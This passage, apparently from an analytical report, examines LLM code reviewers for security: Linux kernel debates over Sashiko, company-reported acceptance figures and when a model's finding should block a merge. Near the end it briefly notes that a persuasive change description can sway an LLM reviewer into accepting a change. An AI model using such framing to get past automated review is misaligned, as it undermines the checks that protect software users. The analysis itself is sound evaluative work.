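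The review found one real bug, which could make the kernel dereference a null pointer when debugging output was on. Morton wrote the fix himself and called most of the other points optional. But Lougher was worn out by the nitpicking and said that models without enough context could send a developer round in circles. He had added a check on block sizes because Sashiko's review called for one, and Claude's review then objected to it.

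A benchmark would count that review as a success if the empty pointer was the known flaw, and it would not penalize the other comments or the contradictory advice. Lougher found them serious enough to consider leaving. If he left, the file system would lose the person who knows it best and who found most of the bugs in that series.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of Sashiko from the autumn, covers a different task. It examines whether reviewers notice design trade-offs, where two solutions both work but have different drawbacks. In one example, a patch had to clear a large block of memory so that old data wouldn't leak. One function clears it faster, while another regularly pauses to let other tasks run. Human reviewers had raised 79 such trade-offs in 72 patch series.

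Sashiko did better than the other existing tools, but its F1 score was only 0.213, which is what a tool with 21% precision and 21% recall would get. The researchers' own system reached 0.259, at about half the cost per review, by looking up how maintainers had decided similar questions. Sashiko's low score suggests that human reviewers raise many points that it wouldn't, even when it can read the whole code base. The score doesn't mean that Sashiko is bad at finding vulnerabilities, because its stages mostly target bugs.

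Whether reviews continue on this scale also depends on who pays. Corbet warned in March that Google might not keep providing free computing, and hoped that kernel developers wouldn't lose the ability to review code themselves in the meantime. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one participant pointed out that developers can run Sashiko on their own machines with any model, and each subsystem's maintainer decides whether to use the reviews. A team using an open model wouldn't depend on Google, but the 53% figure applies only to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

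In November, Alexei Starovoitov, a maintainer of BPF, said that developers were now fixing bugs there faster than new reports arrived. Mason's LLM reviews had started early in BPF. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, passed this on when he announced a test version of Linux 7.4, but he thought most other subsystems hadn't reached that point. Linux Stans notes that the announcement gave no counts and suggests early LLM review as a plausible reason for the improvement, since a bug caught in review never leads to a report. But Starovoitov's own work may explain the improvement just as well. He wrote 40 of the patches in that version, more than anyone else, and many of his patches came with tests.

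## What companies report from LLM review of pull requests

Sashiko's reviews are public, but most companies review their code privately, so outsiders see only the totals companies choose to publish. These totals cover far more reviews than any benchmark, but most come from firms that sell LLM reviewers, and few of the firms count vulnerabilities separately from other bugs.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub

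Anthropic runs its Code Review product on nearly all of its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 54% of them now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before. Anthropic doesn't say whether the tool's own comments count. If they do, any reviewer that comments often would have raised the figure.

Changes of more than 1,000 lines get findings 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 per change. For changes of fewer than 50 lines, the figures are 31% and 0.5. The 0.5 average must include changes without findings, because a change with findings has at least one.

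Large changes get under 7.5 findings per thousand lines, compared with more than 10 for small changes. Large changes may contain a lot of generated or repetitive code with less to find. The tool may also miss more in them, since the models in SecPRBench did worse on flaws that took several files to explain.

Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings from LLM review as incorrect. It gives examples of findings but doesn't say how many were vulnerabilities. In one example, a one-line change would have broken authentication for a production service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether the mistake would have let strangers in or locked users out, and only the first would clearly be a vulnerability.

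*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that pull request authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's LLM reviewer. The rate was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer.

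GitHub's Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site. GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that Copilot comments in 71% of its reviews, with an average of about 5.1 comments per review. The 71% figure doesn't show how many changes had a real problem, although GitHub calls the comments "actionable". In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 reported at least one finding on 85% of the changes whose known flaw had already been repaired.

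GitHub tracks how many comments get a thumbs-up and how many of the flagged issues developers resolve before merging. It publishes neither rate and gives no separate figure for security, but it does report some improvements. For example, a more advanced model raised positive feedback by 6%, though it also made reviews 16% slower.

Winaero reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, uses a similar assistant on up to 90% of its own pull requests. This figure does not measure how often the assistant is right.

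### Cloudflare's internal reviewer

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, built an LLM reviewer for its own engineers and has published the most detailed figures. From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the reviewer completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Half of the reviews took less than 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. The tool reviews a merge request again whenever its author uploads new code, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25.

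At Cloudflare, up to seven specialised reviewers read a change, and a coordinating model merges duplicates and drops findings it classifies as speculative or wrong. Cloudflare instructs the security reviewer to report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous", such as a way around a permission check, and to ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. It found that the list of things not to report was the most valuable part of the prompt.

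| Reviewer | Findings | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Company engineering rules | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| Instructions for AI agents | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Release | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer flags the highest proportion of critical issues, but in its table the code quality reviewer's proportion is about twice as high. The rows add up to 145,207, while the stated total is 159,103. The table has no row for the general reviewer that handles very small changes, which may explain some of the difference.

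The 11,985 security findings make up about 7.5% of the stated total, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many were correct, so this isn't a count of vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities may also be in the code quality row, since a memory error fits either category. When the tool reviews a change again, it must repeat every finding the author hasn't fixed, so one finding could count several times if the totals include repeats.

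Cloudflare's security reviewer doesn't read every change. Changes of up to 10 lines normally go to one general reviewer, and those of up to 100 lines go to a few reviewers. Cloudflare lists the security reviewer only for larger changes and for those that touch files with security-related names. These full reviews made up about 60% of the total. Under these rules, the nine-line curl change that introduced CVE-2026-3805 would probably have gone to only the general reviewer, because it was in file-sharing code. That reviewer could still have caught the flaw, though eight models that were looking for such problems all misdiagnosed it.

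Cloudflare proudly reports that engineers overrode the reviewer 288 times, or in 0.6% of merge requests. The number of merge requests that the reviewer blocked would be a better denominator, but Cloudflare doesn't give it. Engineers overrode up to 60% of blocks if the reviewer blocked 1% of merge requests, but at most 6% if it blocked 10%. Some overrides may also have been unrelated to a finding, since engineers can use them to ship an urgent repair or get past an outage.

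Cloudflare doesn't consider the tool a replacement for human review. It says the LLM reviewers regularly struggle with subtle concurrency bugs and with changes that affect other systems.

### Codex Security

OpenAI sells separate products for finding vulnerabilities and for catching other bugs. Besides the ordinary Codex reviewer, it offers a security review of pull requests, described in *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, and Codex Security, a cloud service that scans a project's commits. The published totals are for Codex Security, which is more like an LLM bug finder that keeps scanning new code than a reviewer that comments before the merge.

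When OpenAI opened the service to more customers in March 2026, it had scanned over 1.2 million commits in 30 days. It reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or roughly one for every 106 commits. Fewer than 0.1% of commits had a reported critical issue. That share would be the same if all 792 findings were wrong, so it doesn't support OpenAI's claim that the tool produces little noise.

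OpenAI also says that false positive rates fell by more than half during the trial. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could have been from 80% to under 40% or from 10% to under 5%. It also doesn't say whether the rate is the share of findings that were wrong or the share of sound code that was flagged.

According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the service had scanned more than 30 million commits by 22 June. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. At the March rate, 30 million commits would produce about 284,000 findings of critical or high severity. Unless that rate has risen a lot, many of the 500,000 must be less severe.

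OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic judgment works. If it depends on whether a later scan reports the flaw again, some of the 500,000 may still be in the code, because a model can miss a flaw in one run that it found in another. The announcement also omits the total number of findings and the number that people rejected, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate.

### What an accepted comment shows

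A comment that leads to an edit may be right, but it may also be trivial or easy to follow. For example, a developer asked to check whether a value is empty can add the check in a few seconds, while proving that the value is never empty could take half an hour. If the developer adds the check to save time, the harmless edit still counts as an acceptance. Developers have even more reason to comply when the reviewer can withhold approval, as Cloudflare's can when a change breaks an enforced company rule.

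OpenAI's developers left the code unchanged after 47% of review comments, but those comments weren't necessarily wrong. Some developers may have agreed but postponed the fix, or decided the problem was too small to matter.

"Resolved" can mean even less than "accepted". Cloudflare's tool treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix", so a count of its resolved findings would include refusals. Anthropic's tool can resolve a discussion automatically, which is meant to happen when a new version of the change fixes the problem. GitHub doesn't define the term for its measure.

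Rejection rates have a different weakness, which is that a comment nobody has marked wrong may be one that nobody has read. If w is the share of findings that are wrong and q is the chance that somebody marks a wrong finding as such, the share marked incorrect is

m = wq

assuming that nobody marks a correct finding as wrong. Take m to be 1%, slightly above what Anthropic reports. If engineers mark every wrong finding, 1% of findings are wrong. If they mark one in twenty and ignore the others, 20% are wrong. Ignoring a comment takes no effort, so q is probably well below 1. OpenAI's 80% positive reactions have the same problem, since they cover only the comments that somebody reacted to.

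An overall acceptance rate also depends very little on the security comments, so it can look respectable even if they are all useless. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments, 8 of them about security (close to Cloudflare's proportion), and developers act on 49 of the other 92. The acceptance rate is 57% if they also act on all 8 security comments and 49% if they act on none.

A company can raise the share of review comments that developers accept by making its reviewer comment less, even if the reviewer gets no better at finding flaws. Developers would probably have accepted most of DeepSeek-V3.2's comments in the test where it found only 6% of the vulnerable changes.

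Missed vulnerabilities don't affect any of these measures. OpenAI comes closest to counting them when it says that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but it gives no number, and other improvements could have had the same effect. Whenever somebody finds a vulnerability, a company that keeps its old reviews could trace the flaw to the change that introduced it, as Airbnb did for its test, and check whether the LLM reviewer flagged it. After a year or two, this would give the reviewer's recall on ordinary work for the vulnerabilities found so far.

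### iCodeReviewer

Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *iCodeReviewer*, report a controlled test and acceptance rates for an LLM reviewer that looks only for security problems. They don't name the company that uses it, presumably Huawei, where two of them work.

Senior developers at the company wrote 38 prompt sequences for the reviewer, each for one kind of flaw. When a developer submits code, an ordinary program analyses it and selects the sequences that could apply. For instance, code that never allocates memory can't leak it, so the model doesn't get the questions about leaks. The selection is meant to prevent false alarms like one from the open model Qwen-2.5, which was given a list of flaw types to look for and reported command injection in a function that never runs a command.

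For complicated flaws, the model answers several simple questions and a fixed rule combines the answers. For example, an integer overflow is dangerous if the program uses the wrong result for something sensitive, such as the amount of memory to allocate. The tool therefore reports an overflow only if the model answers that the program uses the result this way and that it doesn't check any of the numbers in the calculation.

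The tool finds only the kinds of flaw that somebody has written prompts for. Those prompts cover memory and numeric errors, leaked secrets, denial of service and injection. They don't cover missing access checks, which are common in web applications.

Peng and colleagues tested the tool on 345 programs in which the company's reviewers had found a security flaw and 337 that developers had confirmed were false positives. A person or tool had presumably flagged the false positives as flawed, which would make them harder to judge than ordinary secure code.

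| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| iCodeReviewer (with Qwen-2.5) | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5, simple prompt | 74% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1, simple prompt | 67% | 47% |
| Cppcheck, a static analyser | 94% | 8% |

Both measures are averages across types of flaw, weighted by how common each type is in the collection, so the 75% isn't exactly the share of findings that were right. The recall applies only to flaws that human reviewers had caught, as in the test by Yu and colleagues. The models are also old now.

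Three experienced engineers then rated the comments. They judged that 54% described the flaw accurately, 6% were helpful but imprecise, and 40% were misleading. The misleading comments include some that wrongly said there was no security problem, so the 40% combines missed flaws with false alarms.

The company also used iCodeReviewer for a week in two production lines. In the first, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. The reported improvements imply that the previous tool had rates of about 49% and 39%. In the second line, the rate was about 37% higher than the old tool's but still low, perhaps because the software there was more complicated and specialised. Peng and colleagues don't say how many comments any of the rates are based on.

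The 84% is the figure in the paper's summary, but the same tool did well in one part of a company and poorly in another during the same week. An acceptance rate from a different company, with different code and habits, is therefore a weak guide to what a team should expect.

### A vendor's test of its own reviewer

A company that tests its own product usually chooses the code and decides what counts as a bug. These choices can affect the results more than differences between the products do. For example, PRGuard's entire lead over CodeRabbit in identifying flaws came from cases that PRGuard had found.

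OpenAI tested its Codex reviewer with and without custom rules when it began letting teams write their own. A rule might forbid customer data in logs or prevent changes to a message name that other programs depend on. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports that the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was required to find when it had the rules and 58.3% when it didn't.

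The result is useful because many flaws depend on something that only long-standing team members know, though it isn't surprising that a reviewer finds more violations of a rule it has read. But OpenAI built the test and gives no separate figure for vulnerabilities. The test also included safe changes, and Srikanth doesn't say how many the reviewer wrongly flagged, only that broad instructions "could easily create noise".

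A buyer can't learn much from 98% without that number. To check a vendor's claim properly, a buyer would also need to know who paid for the test, who labelled the bugs and whether outsiders can run the same tests.

### More changes than people can review

The companies that publish these figures also have many more changes to review than before. Anthropic says each of its engineers produces three times as much code as a year earlier. Srikanth reports OpenAI's weekly pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026. At Cloudflare, the four-week average rose from about 5,600 merge requests a week to over 8,700. Coding agents are responsible for much of the growth, but the same reviewers have to divide their time between the agents' changes and those that people write.

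*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting some changes skip human review.

If the number of pull requests exactly doubled, every 100 became 200. People would then have reviewed 136, up from 89, or about 50% more. The number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to 64, nearly six times as many. Given the 84% figure, between half and all of those 64 had an automated review.

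Changes written by AI also took up more of the reviewers' time. They were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41, and drew about 9% more human comments. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, with size, author and month held constant. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the researchers think reviewers were looking at them more closely rather than asking for more rework.

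In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who had adopted automated review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with reviews. However, the teams that struggle most to keep up may be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a real benefit. The developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but they also worried about relying on it too much. OpenAI similarly warns that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

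When no person reads a change, the model also has to catch the flaws that human reviewers used to catch. Neither acceptance rates nor tests on merged flaws measure how often it catches them.

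## Whether a finding should block a merge

At most companies, automated checks already block merges, usually stopping a change that fails to compile or fails a test until its author fixes it. Developers accept this because anyone can rerun the failing test and see the same result. An LLM reviewer's finding is a written argument that may be wrong and may not reappear in a second run, so a team has more reason to hesitate before letting it block a merge.

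### From comment to hard block

A team can choose among four levels of force:

| Level | What has to happen before the merge | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory comment | Nothing | The author and the human reviewers |
| Required reply | Somebody changes the code or explains why the finding is wrong | Whoever accepts the explanation |
| Block with override | Somebody fixes the problem, or an authorised person overrides the block | The person who can override |
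| Block without override | The reviewer stops reporting the problem | The model |

A wrong finding wastes more of the author's time at each stricter level. The author only has to read a comment. A required reply also takes investigation, since an author can't honestly reject a claim about memory handling without checking it. With a block, the author must also wait for someone with the authority to override it. If no override exists, the author has to rewrite correct code or repeat the review until the finding disappears.

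Other project settings can unintentionally make an LLM reviewer's comments block a merge. GitHub lets a project prevent merges until someone resolves every review conversation. In such a project, someone must at least click to resolve each LLM comment before merging, even if the product's own policy is only to advise.

### What products do by default

Anthropic's Code Review appears on GitHub as one of the checks on a pull request. According to Anthropic, the check always ends with a neutral result, so GitHub's merge rules never treat it as a failure. A team that wants findings to block a merge has to build that itself. The check publishes counts of important findings, minor findings and older problems, and the team can write a script that fails its own check when there are any important findings.

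That count covers every kind of bug. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* defines the highest level as a bug that should be fixed before merging, which could be a vulnerability or a wrong total on an invoice, so a team that wants to block only vulnerabilities needs more than the count. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, the technical lead writes down what counts as important, and a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, must still approve the change.

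On GitHub, a project can let the static analysis check block a merge. But according to GitHub's documentation in 2025, Copilot's reviews are always comments, which don't block merges or count towards required approvals.

Cloudflare goes furthest of the three by letting its internal reviewer block a merge request, though engineers can override the block. Cloudflare built the tool for its own staff, so it can adjust the rules when they get in the way. A vendor with thousands of customers can't adjust the rules for each one, which may be why Anthropic and GitHub leave the decision to the customer.

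### Five vulnerable changes in a thousand

None of the studies discussed here measures how many ordinary changes introduce a vulnerability, so assume that 5 in every 1,000 do. Assume also that a reviewer blocks 78% of the vulnerable changes, about the share that the best model found in SecPRBench, and 8% of the sound ones, the rate for PRGuard with DeepSeek on repaired controls.

| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
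|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable changes | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Sound changes | 79.6 | 915.4 | 995 |

The reviewer makes about 4 right blocks and 80 wrong ones, so its precision is about 5%. If it wrongly blocked only 0.5% of sound changes, there would be 5 wrong blocks and the precision would be about 44%. The assumed share of vulnerable changes matters just as much:

| Sound changes wrongly blocked | Precision if 1 change in 1,000 is vulnerable | If 5 are | If 20 are |
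|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 44% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 80% | 94% |

The 78% and the 8% come from different tests, and either could be different in practice. SecPRBench counted any finding that explained the flaw, and a reviewer that blocked only on its more certain findings would catch fewer flaws. The 8% was measured on security fixes. Ordinary changes may be easier to judge, but they also contain other bugs that a reviewer might mistake for vulnerabilities. The confidence interval for the 8% runs from 2%, which would give a precision of 16% in this example, to 19%, which would give 2%.

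A test with 50 safe changes is too small to show that a reviewer should be allowed to block merges. A reviewer that wrongly blocks 8% of safe changes would make about four mistakes, but reviewers that wrongly block 0.5% or 0.1% would each most likely make none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a team would need to test about 600 safe changes and find none wrongly blocked.

A team can measure the reviewer's precision on its own code without delaying anyone. It can run the reviewer as an adviser for a few months, record which changes it would have blocked, and have someone check them. In the example, that means about 84 checks per 1,000 changes. These checks do not show how many vulnerabilities the reviewer missed.

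### When a block is worth more than a flag

Low precision doesn't by itself make blocking a bad idea, because a vulnerability can cost far more than a delay. Write L for the loss that a right block prevents and C for the cost of a wrong block. As before, r is the recall, f the false positive rate (here, of blocks) and v the share of changes that are vulnerable. Compared with having no reviewer at all, blocking pays if rvL is greater than f(1 − v)C, or

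L / C > f(1 − v) / (rv)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 79.6 / 3.9, or about 20. If a wrong block wastes one hour of work, blocking saves time overall as long as the average vulnerability it stops would have taken more than 20 hours to deal with, as many would. At a false block rate of 0.5%, the ratio is only 1.3.

However, a team that can block on a finding can also just show it to the author. Most authors will presumably fix a vulnerability once they understand it, and the block adds nothing in those cases. It adds value only when the author would have ignored a correct flag and the human reviewers would have let that pass. Write i for the chance of this, and D for what a wrong block costs beyond the cost of the same finding as a comment. Blocking is better than flagging if

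L / D > f(1 − v) / (rvi)

| Correct flags that people would ignore | Break-even ratio at a false block rate of 8% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 204 | 13 |
| 2% | 1,021 | 64 |

Suppose people ignore one correct flag in ten, and a wrong block takes up an extra hour. With a false block rate of 8%, the team spends about 204 hours, or five working weeks, for each additional vulnerability it stops. That would have been a small amount of time to stop Heartbleed, but it would be far too much for most of the low-severity flaws that curl confirmed in 2026.

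The formula also assumes that blocking a vulnerable change leads the developer to fix the vulnerability. CodeRabbit gave the wrong reason for 8 of its 24 blocks on vulnerable changes. If a third of such blocks lead the developer to work on the wrong problem and the vulnerability is then merged, the 204 hours become 306.

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers merge a vulnerability despite a correct flag. A company that uses its old reviews to measure recall could also count these cases. If they are very rare, the company has little to gain from blocking merges.

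The chance that people ignore a correct flag also depends on precision. An author who has seen 20 wrong findings for every right one will stop reading closely. Blocking does the most damage when the reviewer is noisy, because it wrongly stops more merges. That is also when blocking looks most attractive, because people ignore so many findings. Reducing the noise should come before blocking, since it makes authors more attentive and wrong blocks rarer.

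### Static analysers at Google and Facebook

Companies faced much the same problem with static analysers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tools went from optional help to a normal part of review during the 2010s, with Google's Tricorder and Facebook's Infer as prominent examples.

In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) count a finding as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. A technically correct finding can still count as one if the developer didn't understand it or didn't think it mattered. Tricorder, Google's static analysis platform, accepts an analyser for comments during review only if fewer than 10% of its findings are effective false positives. Google also lets some checks stop the code from compiling,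 which is a hard block, but only if they produce no effective false positives.

So a block had to meet a much higher bar than a comment. An LLM reviewer's comments might meet the 10% limit if developers also value the ordinary bugs it finds. It would be far harder for blocks for vulnerabilities to meet even that looser limit. If 5 changes in 1,000 are vulnerable and the reviewer catches 78% of them, it could wrongly block only about one sound change in 2,300 without exceeding that limit.

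Facebook's developers fixed far more of the problems found by Infer, a static analyzer, when they received the reports during code review. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) write in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* that Infer at first ran overnight and gave developers a list of problems in existing code. They fixed almost none of them. When Facebook ran the same analysis on each change and posted the results as review comments, developers fixed more than 70%. During review, the author still remembers the code, and the report goes to the person who can best act on it. After an overnight run, somebody first has to work out who should fix each problem, and fixing it interrupts other work.

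Facebook got this improvement without requiring developers to fix anything. An LLM reviewer that comments within minutes of the upload has the same advantage, so blocking the merge would add less than it would for a tool that reports a week later. However, Infer follows fixed rules, and developers may find its reports easier to believe than a model's.

### Andrew Morton's rule for Sashiko

The Linux kernel's memory-management developers argued in March 2026 over whether to require a reply. Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* posted nine patches that simplified one function. Morton, who decides what enters the memory-management tree, accepted them for testing. Half a day later, Sashiko's review raised several possible problems. Morton disliked learning of these after he had accepted the patches, and suggested waiting 24 hours after each version so that the author could read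 the review and prepare a new version if necessary.

Two days later Morton went further and said he wouldn't accept a series until Sashiko could apply it to its copy of the code and its questions were all "resolved or convincingly refuted". This is a required reply, but it comes close to a block that only Morton could override, because he would judge whether a refutation was convincing.

Stoakes answered, "Andrew, for crying out loud. Please don't do this." He had spent a 13-hour day revising three patch series, and Sashiko couldn't apply two of them even though they applied cleanly to the memory-management tree, a problem authors could do nothing about. He also expected the rule to add work for the already overloaded maintainers of the individual parts.

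Morton replied that the first rule of kernel development is not to add bugs. He wrote that a tool that is right half the time deserves a look, and that it would be worth merging less code to have fewer bugs. He then searched his own emails about Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the patch's author had replied that the patch needed changes, in two that it didn't, and in one Morton couldn't tell. A few more replies said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 reviews had no reply yet.

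Stoakes read the same numbers differently, counting ten unanswered emails as failures. By his count, 22 of 35 reviews, or 63%, were right about at least one thing, and he thought about half of the individual comments were valid. If all ten unanswered reviews were also right about something, the share would be 91%, so the true figure per review could be anywhere between 63% and 91%. Morton's count also covers only reviews that he had written to authors about, so it leaves out patches on which Sashiko found nothing.

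Both men accepted that roughly half of the comments could be wrong. They disagreed about who should pay for checking them. Stoakes listed what he expected to go wrong with a mandatory rule:

- A newcomer might keep revising a patch to satisfy invented problems until a reviewer has to step in.
- Sashiko might contradict a human maintainer.
- Morton might quietly leave out a series because its author hadn't answered a false finding.
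- Each new run can raise new points, so a series might never settle.
- Some findings are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter.

Two of these fears came true for Lougher in November, when Claude's review objected to a check that he had added because of Sashiko's.

Pedro Falcato, another developer, thought the rule almost insulting, because the project didn't require its human experts to review a patch before the merge. Mike Rapoport, who also helps maintain the code, counted the patches merged without a recorded review. Their share had fallen from 40% in Linux 6.15 to between 9% and 14% in the next four releases, after the project made named people responsible for individual parts of the code. Rapoport concluded that if Sashiko's reviews were worth slowing down for, so were reviews by people, who can also judge whether code will be easy to maintain.

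Delay can also reduce testing in this project. Morton puts new patches into an unstable tree early so that they sometimes get weeks of extra testing before they reach the stable one. Holding a patch back until its author has answered every finding would take away some of that time. Wrongly blocking a patch could therefore let through a bug that testing would have found.

Gushchin, Sashiko's developer, didn't support a rule covering every finding either, partly because the results can change from one run to the next, but he thought it reasonable to require answers to critical and high-severity findings. Stoakes wanted to leave the decision to the maintainers of each part, who would use Sashiko as a tool, look mainly at the serious findings, and act only on those they could confirm without taking too long.

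The rule became looser in practice. Morton soon called Sashiko "primarily an author tool", according to *[PATCH 0/2] Docs/admin-guide/mm/damon* (2026). He waited when an author promised a new version, and took a closer look himself when an author called the findings nonsense. *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* proposes a guideline for DAMON, a part of memory management, under which authors are only "encouraged" to check the reviews and share their opinions.

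At the end of May, a developer asked whether Sashiko was now mandatory, because Morton had just told him to base his patches on a version of the code that Sashiko could handle. Morton (2026), in *[PATCH 00/16] lib/cpumask*, knew of no team that required it. But such a request can work much like a rule when it comes from the person who merges the code.

A team that requires replies to findings before merging should also exempt findings about older code. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, about a fifth of the reviews included such findings. Anthropic counts them separately, which makes them easy to exclude.

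### Conditions for a block

A team can block merges on a few findings and leave the rest as comments, which authors can still act on. The blocking rule can then miss many vulnerabilities without making anyone worse off, as long as the findings it blocks on are nearly always correct.

A reproduced proof of concept is the most convincing condition because it works much like a failing test. The reviewer should also run it on the code from before the change, to exclude older flaws and faulty tests. If the reviewer could demonstrate half of the vulnerabilities it finds and wrongly blocked one sound change in 1,000, it would block about two vulnerable changes and one sound one per 1,000 changes, a precision of about 66%. The demonstration and wrong-block rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the program. For a C library with good tests, demonstrating a memory error may be routine.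 A team whose worst flaws are missing access checks would get little from this condition.

High severity is a weaker condition. It raises L, since the team blocks only where the loss could be large, but a finding can be rated critical and still be false. Models also overrate severity, as Anthropic's open-source campaign showed. A team could instead apply stricter rules based on where the code is, such as in code that checks passwords or reads files from strangers. People can list these sensitive places in advance, but the list can easily be too short, as flaws like the one in curl's file-sharing code show.

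A third condition is a confirmed diagnosis. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* calls a block attributable if the review also names the right flaw and supports it with facts from the repository. A team can't score that in advance because it doesn't know the right answer, but it can require every blocking finding to state which behaviour is unsafe, what condition is missing and which lines prove it. These details help developers refute a wrong finding faster and avoid misunderstanding a correct one.

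A person can also confirm the finding before the block takes effect. In the example with 84 findings per 1,000 changes, a security engineer who needs 15 minutes for each would spend 21 hours and confirm about four vulnerabilities. Roughly five hours per vulnerability is reasonable if the flaw is serious, and developers who submitted the 80 sound changes would have to wait for the engineer's decision but not defend their code. The 15 minutes are a guess, and Stoakes's last objection suggests that some findings would take much longer. A small project may also have no security engineer.

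Every block based on a model's judgment needs a quick override, because even a good rule will sometimes stop an urgent fix. A good override requires a short reason and a second person's approval. If a change's author can override the block alone, the block only requires them to reply to the finding. That may be enough, since it still prevents people from merging without reading the finding.

The recorded reasons would also show whether the rule works. If developers override most blocks for one kind of finding, the team can turn that kind back into a comment, much as Google does with analysers that developers find unhelpful. Someone should still check a sample of the overrides, because developers in a hurry will sometimes override a correct block.

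On current evidence, a team has a good case for letting the reviewer block a merge when it has reproduced the failure, as long as the block can be overridden. The case for blocking on an unsupported argument is poor, and there is no case for a block that can't be overridden unless the team has measured the false block rate on its own changes.

### A bot's review tag

In May 2026, kernel developers also argued over approvals. A person who has reviewed a patch can add a line beginning "Reviewed-by:", and some parts of the kernel require one before the merge. Sashiko had started sending this line for patches in which it found no problems.

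Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that a tool can't make such a statement. The kernel's rules describe the tag as a first-person statement of opinion that a patch has no remaining serious problems. Guenter Roeck replied that no rule excluded AI, and that he now trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones. Kozlowski estimated that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false, while Roeck thought that 80% to 90% of those he had seen were true. They work on different code and may have meant different things by "false", but the gap is a reason not to set one policy for the whole kernel.

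Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the text of the rule, said he had been thinking of human reviewers and suggested "Scanned-by" for automated ones. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who also took part, gave a more practical reason. People who add their names to a change accept binding responsibility for it. Many tools send later messages about that code to everyone named there, so someone reporting a bug two years later reaches a person who once understood the change, while a message to a bot's address may reach nobody.

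Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, agreed that automated tools shouldn't add such tags. Gushchin had only wanted to tell maintainers that a review had finished without findings. He stopped sending the tags and accepted a plain sentence with a link instead.

Bots have long put "Reported-by:" tags on kernel bugs without a similar dispute. Kroah-Hartman pointed out that this tag shows that a problem exists, which other people can check. Checking a statement that there are no serious problems requires doing the review again.

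The developers didn't settle whether authors must respond to a model's review, and each maintainer can still decide. Laurent Pinchart opposed requiring it, partly because he considers using these tools an ethical choice that each person should make. Mauro Carvalho Chehab wanted authors to take every bot's reports into account, and thought an LLM reviewer with only 20% to 30% of a human reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it was good at spotting security problems.

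### What silence from a model means

A change is less likely to be vulnerable if the review finds nothing. In the example, 1.1 of the 916.5 changes that pass are vulnerable, or about 1.2 per 1,000 instead of 5. But people may read a change less carefully once they know the model found nothing, and the flaws that remain are the ones the model is bad at finding. Since models tend to miss the same flaws, a second model that also finds nothing adds little reassurance.

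A lack of findings can also mean that the reviewer never examined the change. Sashiko skips patches that it can't apply, and under Cloudflare's rules a very small change may not go to the security reviewer. Anthropic's tool posts a short confirmation when it finds nothing, so developers can tell a finished review from a missing one. A persuasive description of a change can also make an LLM reviewer more likely to accept it.

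In most of the SecPRBench cases where the model missed the vulnerability, it reported some other problem. A developer who fixes that problem and gets a clean second review has good reason to feel reassured, even though the vulnerability is still there.

### Replacing human approval

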